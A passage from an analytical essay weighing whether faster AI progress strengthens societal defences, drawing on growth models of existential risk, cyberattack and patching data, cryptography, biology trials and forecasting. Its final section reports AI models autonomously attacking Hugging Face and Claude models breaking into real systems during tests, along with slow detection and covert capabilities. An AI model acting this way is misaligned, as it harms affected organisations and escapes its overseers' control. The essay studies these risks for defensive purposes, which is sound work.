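*The Future of Poverty* (Fajardo-Gonzalez, Nguyen and Corral Rodas, 2025), another World Bank paper, projects that climate change could nearly double the number of extremely poor people by 2050. Dawn's *Climate change may push 41m more into extreme poverty by 2050* (2025) gives the increase as 41 million. If that is nearly a doubling, the paper's projection for a stable climate must be only 40 to 50 million extremely poor people, less than a tenth of what Bentze and colleagues expect. A lower poverty line could explain some of the gap, but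 most of it probably comes from faster assumed growth. The World Bank has warned that at current growth rates extreme poverty will still be well above 3% of the world's population in 2050, or roughly 300 million people, which makes the paper's stable-climate projection look doubtfully optimistic.

Dawn also reports that the number of poor people could rise by up to 148.8 million, as if warming would cause the increase. In the paper, that figure comes from a hypothetical 10% rise in inequality in every country.

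### If poor countries catch up slowly

The growth forecast also affects how much the world should spend on emissions cuts. Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues studied this in *Optimal Climate Policy and the Future of World Economic Development* (2019), using RICE, the regional version of DICE. Such models usually assume that poor countries' *total factor productivity*, their output from a given amount of labour and capital, will gradually catch up with that of rich countries. Budolfson and colleagues point out that in the past it has often caught up very slowly or not at all.

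Assuming that poor countries catch up more slowly raises the best carbon tax in the near term and lowers it in the long term. The tax is higher at first because future climate damage would hit poorer people, who suffer more from each dollar lost, and lower later because a poorer world can afford less.

To see the size of the first effect, suppose a country with an income of $2,000 a head grows for fifty years. Its income per head reaches $14,213 if it grows by 4% a year and $5,383 if it grows by 2%. Many of these models use a welfare formula in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income raised to the power 1.5, so a dollar of damage counts 4.3 times as much with slow growth. But with slow growth there is also less income to lose. If damage takes the same share of income in both cases, as RICE assumes, the welfare loss per person is about 1.6 times as large with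 slow growth.

If growth also makes people less vulnerable, as Schelling argued, the slow-growing country loses a larger share of its income as well. With Tol's −0.36, its welfare loss is about 2.3 times as large, rather than 1.6 times. So the more growth protects people, the more valuable early emissions cuts become for countries that fail to grow.

Population matters in a similar way, because the model adds up everyone's welfare. Population growth of 1% a year cancels a 1% pure rate of time preference. With the UN's low population path, the best policy allows about 0.75°C more warming than with the high path. Today's best carbon tax is considerably higher if the future population is large and poor countries are also slow to catch up. Budolfson and colleagues used a median UN projection of 4.2 billion Africans in 2100. The UN has since lowered that projection, which somewhat weakens the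 population part of their argument but not the part about slow catch-up.

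## The parallel argument that fast AI progress strengthens defences

Supporters of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) make an argument much like Schelling's. Most accept that AI could help criminals break into a hospital's computers or help terrorists design a virus, and some accept that a system more capable than its makers might escape their control. But they argue that AI progress also makes societies richer, speeds up medical research, finds software flaws before attackers do and improves forecasts of storms and epidemics. Slowing it would delay these protections as well as the dangers, while people continued to die of cancer and the world still faced nuclear weapons and natural pandemics.

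Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment firm, has made the argument about technology in general. He wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", as quoted in the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*. James Pethokoukis, an American policy writer, applied the idea to AI in the newsletter *AI acceleration*, which has a section on "Why faster may be safer". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, puts it more bluntly: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented.

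### Speeding up everything, or only defences

All of these statements favour faster progress across the board. In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a narrower idea called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. It means building technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and more secure software, without giving one government or company control over everybody else. Buterin doesn't want all AI to go faster. In a 2025 follow-up, he considered cutting the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if people needed the time to prepare.

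*Differential development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, sometimes by slowing the dangerous ones. It doesn't depend on Buterin's preference for decentralisation. A government that paid for vaccine research and restricted work on making viruses more contagious would be practising differential development. Doubling the budget for all of biology would be general acceleration. As with bed nets and economic growth, evidence that the targeted policy works is not evidence that the general one does.

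### How faster progress could lower total risk

The formal case for general acceleration comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They study *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Their *hazard rate* is the chance of such a catastrophe per year:

yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, x is the share of that amount they actually consume, and k is a constant. People give up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for pandemic detection or banning risky products. In the main example α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the whole gain, yearly risk doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was, x halves and yearly risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, or ½.

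Richer people have more reason to choose safety because an extra 1% of consumption adds less to their welfare and they have a better future to lose. The strength of the effect depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At a γ of 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, doubling consumption makes an extra 1% worth 29% less. They show that if γ is above 1, the best policy eventually lowers yearly risk fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely, but that catastrophe is certain in the end if γ is 1 or less.

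Yearly risk therefore rises at first, while people adopt dangerous technologies and spend little on safety, and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution. To bring risk down, people have to give up a lot of consumption. In their example, technology grows by 2% a year, but consumption grows by only 0.8% a year in the long run. A century after people start paying for safety, they are giving up at least 70% of what they could consume.

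Faster progress lowers total risk in this model because people spend fewer years at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year, a figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. Over a dangerous period of 100 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If faster progress shortens the period to 50 years, the total is 4.9%. Faster progress helps even while yearly risk is rising, because people would have to pass through the same levels anyway. But if yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast progress is.

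The effect is smaller in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own example, where a sudden ten-year leap in technology today raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

### Risk attached to each invention

Shortening the dangerous period reduces *state risk*, the risk of living with a technology, such as a stockpile of nuclear weapons or an AI model that anyone can download and misuse. It doesn't necessarily reduce *transition risk*, the risk of introducing a technology, such as training an AI whose abilities nobody can predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation. In a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader pointed out that drawing the balls faster would bring the risk of a black one forward without changing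 how likely it is to be drawn.

The table shows the total risk under three assumptions, with 20 dangerous inventions in the second and third rows.

| Assumption | Over 100 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% risk for each year | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% risk for each invention | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% risk for each invention, or 1% if they come twice as fast | 9.5% | 18.2% |

The last row could apply if companies in a hurry test their systems less. It could also apply if Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher cited in the same discussion, is right that extra people and computing power help build unsafe AI more than they help build safe AI.

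If both state risk and transition risk exist, there is a safest speed. In the abstract of a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that this speed is typically above zero and "may easily be high". But a speed above zero can be slower than today's. Suppose that at today's speed state risk adds up to 10% and transition risk to 2.5%, and that each doubling of speed halves the first figure and doubles the second. The safest speed is then twice today's. If the two figures are swapped, it is half of today's.

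The case for faster AI therefore depends on how much of its risk is transitional. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 10% risk from unaligned AI this century. If faster progress raised a one-off risk of that size to 11%, the increase would cancel the benefit of the ten-year leap.

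A pause also looks better if researchers keep working on safety during it. 2PM's essay claims that freezing progress guarantees eventual catastrophe, which is true of a permanent freeze in which yearly risk stays the same. But at 0.1% a year, a five-year pause adds a risk of only about 0.5%. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause in AI development stops transition risk altogether, while state risk continues but falls as safety researchers learn more. A year of their work cuts all later risk to about 36% of what it would have been. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same rate of learning, explains that this figure comes from fitting the model to a judgement about risk rather than from measurement.

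### Will richer societies buy enough safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a government chooses the best policy, even if it cares little about the distant future, but real governments and companies compete. Another comment in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* discussion points out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AI with general, human-level abilities. In their model, companies race above a certain market size even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

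Leigh thinks markets reward dangerous capabilities more than defences, because a company keeps much of the profit from a more powerful model, while the benefits of a safeguard spread to rivals and future generations. He sees the problem as the "composition of innovation" rather than its speed.

Current spending suggests that policy is far from optimal. According to Leigh, the economist Charles Jones estimates that spending more than 8% of GDP on reducing AI's existential risk could be justified even for people who put no value on future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk around 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. They consider that a great underestimate of safety effort in their broader sense, which includes the consumption people forgo because of regulation, but the gap between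 it and Jones's figure is still enormous.

Wealth also buys safety only if people still control the money. Growiec and Prettner (2025) warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that an advanced AI's values might become fixed before anyone realises that growing consumption raises the risk, in which case nobody may take the necessary measures.

According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection, that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 version risk rises directly with technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers him. They still have to assume that β is larger than α, so that safety spending can outpace the danger. If it can't, avoiding catastrophe would require consumption to fall towards zero, and the speed of progress would make no difference.

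They acknowledge that their result covers only a "perfectly balanced" acceleration of everything that affects risk, and that it could reverse otherwise. In one of their examples, safety tools improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. Survival is then possible if technology advances slowly enough, but a sufficiently large acceleration makes catastrophe certain. This is a serious problem for applying the result to AI, because training better models faster does not speed up courts, treaties or hospital building to the same extent.

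Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say their paper is not an argument against regulation, and they distance themselves from Andreessen on this point. In their model, wealth makes the world safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

### How much risk would AI's benefits justify?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) instead asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's benefits. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), starts from a world with 2% growth and a 1% yearly death rate, and treats adopting AI as a one-time risk of human extinction. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

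| γ | Growth rises to 10% | Income becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble on advanced AI, because there is a limit to the welfare that consumption can bring. Longer lives through better medicine would justify a much larger gamble. Jones writes that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", since both concern the chance of staying alive.

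Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration needs γ to be above 1, because otherwise wealth will not make people buy enough safety. But the further γ is above 1, the less risk is worth taking for extra wealth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites similar economic models as a reason to take seriously the view that safety deserves more weight than faster growth. It also presents the opposing argument that faster growth may be worth a higher yearly risk if it reduces the number of risky years.

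Jones's cutoffs apply to a gamble with fixed odds, but he notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety research improves the odds. We can estimate the harm of waiting in his units. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay would expose everyone to an extra 0.5% chance of dying, so Andreessen is right that delay can lead to deaths. But counting only people alive today, waiting another year saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

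### When defences take time to spread

The growth models barely cover how long a society takes to put a defence in place. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI capabilities that have already spread to a given extent. For example, a company can defend against fraudulent emails by making its staff's contact details harder to obtain, training staff to recognise the emails and limiting what a stolen password gives access to.

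Bernardi and colleagues make an argument that should partly appeal to supporters of acceleration. They think restrictions on AI will become harder to enforce as it gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions can also block good uses, since a model without any knowledge of virology can't help students or vaccine researchers. But Bernardi and colleagues see fast progress as an obstacle to adaptation, because new problems may arrive before institutions can deal with the old ones. Societies took decades to act on smoking, for example, after its dangers were widely understood.

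Suppose every defence takes 18 months to spread. If a new threat appears every two years, defenders finish dealing with each one six months before the next arrives, and an average of 0.75 threats lack a widespread defence at any time. If a new threat appears every year, the average doubles to 1.5, because there is always at least one such threat and for half of each year there are two.

Faster progress can raise the average number of undefended threats at any one time without raising total exposure. Twenty threats that each go undefended for 18 months add up to 30 years of exposure, whether they arrive over 20 years or 40. On these assumptions, speed adds to the total harm only if two threats at once do more harm than the same two in succession. That seems likely when the same overworked security team or health ministry has to handle both.

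Attackers also tend to get new capabilities late. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an *adaptation buffer*. In a 2025 post, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains that the first model with a dangerous ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a similar model can often run on a good laptop. In the meantime, defenders know what is coming and can prepare, for instance by fixing the software that runs a power grid or stockpiling protective masks.

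If progress speeds up everywhere, the buffer shrinks. The table assumes defenders start work as soon as the first dangerous model exists, and a 12-month buffer falls to 6 months when progress is twice as fast. In the third row, developing a fix takes half of the 18 months, and approving and installing it takes the other half. AI can speed up only the development.

| | Buffer | Time to spread a defence | Exposure per threat | Total for 20 threats |
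|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months | 10 years |
| Twice as fast, defence no faster | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months | 20 years |
| Twice as fast, fixes developed faster | 6 months | 13.5 months | 7.5 months | 12.5 years |
| Twice as fast, every step faster | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months | 5 years |

With these figures, faster progress makes people safer only if the time to spread a defence falls from 18 months to less than 12. That depends more on how quickly a water company or a hospital can change its systems than on how capable the models are.

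One reply is that leading companies can give their newest models to defenders first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this, and Toner thinks it can work to some extent. But a reader of Toner's post remarked that "automation isn't automatic", because somebody has to prepare organisations to use the tools. Supporters of acceleration could also argue that the buffer won't necessarily shrink if only the leading companies speed up. That would require cheaper models to fall further behind, but rivals usually copy whatever made the leaders faster.

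Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous capabilities and forecasting them earlier, but thinks restricting access indefinitely would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Toner also doesn't expect adaptation to work well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of that problem.

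### How the AI argument differs from the climate argument

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the hazard? | Mostly richer countries, while growth in the poorest adds very little | The companies and countries that lead the progress |
| Can growth continue without the hazard? | Increasingly, with cheap clean energy | Only partly, because many capabilities serve both attack and defence |
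| How fast does the hazard change? | Over decades | Over months or a few years |
| Whom does progress protect? | Mainly the country that grows | Whoever installs the defences, or everyone if it prevents extinction |
| Can people survive a failure? | Usually, though not always | Usually after a cyberattack, but not after extinction |

Some of these comparisons are already in the literature. Bernardi and colleagues liken restrictions on AI capabilities to emissions cuts, and say AI is especially hard to adapt to because of its pace, scale and indirect ways of causing harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare their risk curve with the one for pollution. Leigh writes that the coordination problems that complicated climate and nuclear negotiations also lead countries to spend too little on defence against superintelligence and bioterrorism. None of them makes the other comparisons in the table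 or applies Schelling's argument to AI, so the conclusions that follow are inferences from their work.

Schelling's argument is strongest for countries like Ethiopia, whose growth barely affects the hazard. A leading AI company is in a different position, because the model that strengthens its customers' defences may itself be the new hazard. A poor country that uses existing AI to improve its clinics is much closer to Ethiopia's position. Schelling's argument therefore supports spreading useful AI to such countries more clearly than it supports building more powerful models sooner.

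Climate policy also has substitutes that AI policy lacks, such as solar farms in place of coal plants. No one has found a way to build an AI that excels at finding software flaws for defenders but is useless to attackers, so separating the benefits from the danger depends more on who gets access and when.

Economic growth has more time to work as a defence against warming than against AI threats. Warming is gradual, so a country has decades to grow richer as the hazard increases, but a new AI threat can arrive before the extra wealth has paid for any defences. However, software can spread across the world in a day, while a sea wall takes years to build. Where a defence requires only a software update, AI's speed may help defenders more than growth helps a country threatened by the sea.

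Preventing an AI catastrophe would protect people everywhere, as emissions cuts do, but the benefits of faster AI may be spread much less evenly. Jones's model implies that people in poor countries should be willing to accept more risk for higher incomes, because each extra dollar matters more to them. Yet they have little influence over how fast American and Chinese companies develop AI, and they would face the same risk of extinction even if little of the new wealth reached them.

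Much climate adaptation has come from surviving failures. Odisha built its warning system after the 1999 cyclone, and France improved its response to heat after the 2003 heatwave. Countries can learn from cyberattacks in the same way, and probably from most epidemics. Leigh stresses that extinction allows no such recovery, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that some lesser harms from AI could also be permanent. Climate change has irreversible dangers too, such as the ice sheet collapse that worried Schelling.

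## Evidence on whether defences are keeping pace with AI

The example of threats and defences spreading at different speeds used invented figures, but real ones now exist for some of the dangers. The most direct measure is realised harm, such as the number of people whose data criminals have stolen. Two other useful measures are how long people take to misuse a new AI capability and how long defenders take to repair a known weakness. If repairs usually come before misuse, defenders are keeping pace even when attempted attacks are rising.

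Attacks are much easier to count than prevented attacks. When a software update saves a company from losing its customers' data, no database records it. Disaster records have the same gap, since a storm that kills nobody may be left out. Attack counts are therefore weak evidence of how much AI has helped defenders, though they also miss break-ins that nobody has noticed.

### Cyberattacks since September 2026

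In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform both attack and defence within months. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since the warning, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

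By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used *agentic offensive frameworks*, software originally meant for security testers that uses AI agents to look for ways into a network. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The frameworks search more quickly and thoroughly than a person without them, and they cost little to run because attackers pair them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

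The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So the defences already exist, but many organisations have not put them in place. Those gaps often went unexploited when attackers had to search by hand. Now an AI agent can take just minutes to find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

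The judgement covers only attacks that the NCSC has seen. Today's frameworks are easy to detect because they are noisy, but the agency warns that future ones may not be. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that Anthropic's reports on misuse are limited, because Anthropic can monitor only its own models and skilled attackers may deliberately use others.

Japan has the best public figures on actual breaches. Companies there must tell the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, when they suspect that intruders have reached personal data. The Commission published the counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

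| 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day | Reports involving more than 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 | 7 |
| July and August | 447 | 7.2 | 7 |
| September | 303 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 52 | 22 |

Companies had filed only 1,256 such reports in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The total of 260 million since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

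A fivefold jump in the daily rate within a month is unlikely to be noise. Very large breaches rose about as steeply as the rest, so the increase isn't just companies reporting more of the small ones. But the figures are preliminary, and when a contractor loses data, both the contractor and its client may report it, so an attack on one big supplier could produce many reports. The regulator also doesn't attribute the breaches to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, states that AI tools powered many of the attacks but doesn't give a share.

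### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has also made defenders much better at finding flaws. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote fixes for 11. A year later, according to the NCSC's head, big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

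These are counts of fixes that developers have written. Nobody seems to publish how many computers have installed them, which matters more for safety. A published fix can even help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then look for systems without the update.

Suppose software makers publish 100 fixes a month and a hospital takes a month to install each one. At any time, the hospital has about 100 known flaws that it hasn't repaired. If AI raises the number of fixes to 300 a month and the hospital still takes a month to install each one, it will have about 300. To get back to 100, it has to install each fix within ten days. The hospital will be safer in the end, because each repair removes a flaw that an attacker might have found first, but until it catches up it will have more known flaws waiting to be repaired.

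The NCSC calls this rush of updates a "patch wave" and has told organisations to prepare for it, as The Record reports. On 1 December it published more urgent advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models broke through the hardest practice network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the testers had not planted any flaw for the models to find. The agency now wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

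Few can do that, and AI helps less with installing fixes than with finding flaws. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explained why in September. Attack software gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in has worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker almost no harm. Defensive software gets less clear feedback, and it acts on live systems. A bad patch or firewall rule can shut a company down as effectively as an attack, so a person has to approve each step. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat intelligence, and thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now.

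That seems right for late 2026. Attackers began using AI within months, while many organisations have yet to fix weaknesses that are years old. These organisations had warning, since the NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes in the period to 2027. The evidence is much weaker on how long the imbalance will last, because the record number of fixes could make software considerably harder to attack once people install them.

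### Cryptography

The clearest case of defenders getting a warning came in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had independently found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

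A replacement was ready because cryptographers had worried for decades that quantum computers would one day break common forms of encryption. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST began choosing methods that would resist them, and it published the first of these *post-quantum* standards in 2024. They rely on different mathematics, and the new weaknesses do not affect them. This is an excellent example of differential development, although nobody planned it with AI in mind.

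Installing the replacement takes the most time. A 2022 US memorandum set 2035 as the goal for switching government systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Both know what is wrong and have some of the best engineers in the world, yet they still need up to seven more months. Banks, hospitals and makers of payment terminals will probably need much longer.

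Nobody knows how much time defenders have. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third could do the same, and the joint statement points out that other countries have laboratories too. Secrecy lengthens the defenders' head start, but because the companies have not named the affected algorithms, a bank cannot replace the weak ones first.

The official warnings were hard to interpret. On 2 December three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi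 and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

Both notices may be correct. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once someone has learned to exploit the flaws. If the weaknesses affect encryption rather than digital signatures, switching to the new standards protects future messages but not the recorded ones, which is a serious problem for a spy agency but a minor one for an online shopper.

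The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The flaws were there for anyone to find, and it is better that companies willing to report them found them first. But those companies' progress also brings forward the date when others can find them. The case supports testing models before release and telling defenders first much more than it supports making every model more capable sooner.

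### How long the head start lasts

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it without supervision, so the lag between the best models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures Toner's adaptation buffer.

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the most capable models by about three months on average. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind. Either lag is much shorter than the 12-month buffer in the invented example, and shorter than the time Anthropic and OpenAI need to change their own cryptography.

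The lag is only a rough guide. It is based on general test scores, and a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower. It also starts when the leading models are released, but companies can use unreleased models to warn defenders earlier, as happened with the cryptographic flaws. On the other hand, criminals who buy stolen or resold access to commercial models don't have to wait for an open model.

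Developers of open models can remove some dangerous knowledge. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. The filtering removed about a sixth of the gain over the predecessor, and the rest came from general improvement. Moonshot made the model available to download within two weeks of its release.

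### Biology

No known biological attack has depended on AI. That is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks are so rare that several more years would probably pass without one even if AI had made them much easier. Researchers therefore test what people can do with AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. The rest had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants any techniques, and they had to work out which materials to request.

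| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row means very little, because only nine people finished. The data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

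The models were weakest at designing genetic material, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. So in mid-2025 AI gave novices modest help at most, and much of the difficulty lay in hands-on skills.

Models have improved greatly since then. In its September 2026 system card (a safety document) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In November Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to a critic of "concerning results" in trials of how much models help with biology, and said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. The commentator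 Mowshowitz (2026) reprints this reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, are the main new defence, and they can fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers. Classifiers also do nothing about open-weight models that people run at home.

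Defences outside the AI companies have made some progress. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Microsoft researchers and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, and the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders often failed to recognise the new versions. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and the makers updated their tools, which then caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. But screening protects people only if suppliers use it, and many countries don't require them to.

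Faster vaccine design may help little in an outbreak. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but no regulator approved it until December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, so AI would have to speed those up to make a large difference.

It is too early to say whether defences are keeping pace with AI in biology. Models are getting more dangerous faster than governments are tightening the screening of DNA orders. The only large trial had a mostly reassuring result, but it tested models that are now well over a year old. Repeating it with current models would be more informative than running more written tests.

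### Hurricane forecasts

AI has made hurricane forecasts more accurate, and it worsens hurricanes only through the emissions of its data centres. Better forecasts don't change how storms behave, whereas hackers can adapt when defences against them improve.

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts a storm three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) found that in the season up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and matched them on storm strength.

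An extra day of warning gives people more time to leave and lets officials evacuate a smaller stretch of coast. But nobody has yet measured how many lives it has saved, and governments still have to alert people and move them. Indian forecasters warned Myanmar about Cyclone Nargis two days before it struck in 2008, and tens of thousands of people died because the government did little of either. A better forecast would help Bangladesh, where volunteers spread warnings by megaphone, more than a country without such volunteers.

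Defence is clearly ahead here. But the gain comes from a specialised model trained on weather data, so it is evidence for differential development rather than general acceleration.

### AI systems that misbehave

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some systems have already caused harm outside the laboratory, though it has been minor so far. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its computers. Days later OpenAI revealed that its models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

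Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. So the incidents were partly caused by human error and don't show that Claude meant to harm anyone.

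The time Anthropic took to notice is more worrying. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A first search of about 141,000 records had missed it because Anthropic had left out a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Detection this slow can help prevent later break-ins, but it can't stop an attack in progress.

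METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. It appeared under terms that let Anthropic veto it, although the company removed nothing.

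In terms of the flood example, the town is dry because the river is low, and nobody has shown that the levee would hold. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 5% chance that it would try if it could, and a 40% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. If the three are independent, the total risk is 0.02%. If progress raises the first figure to 50%, the total risk rises to 1%. Training and safeguards together would then have to become fifty times as effective to bring it back to 0.02%.

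Anthropic's case depends heavily on the first figure. Its *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

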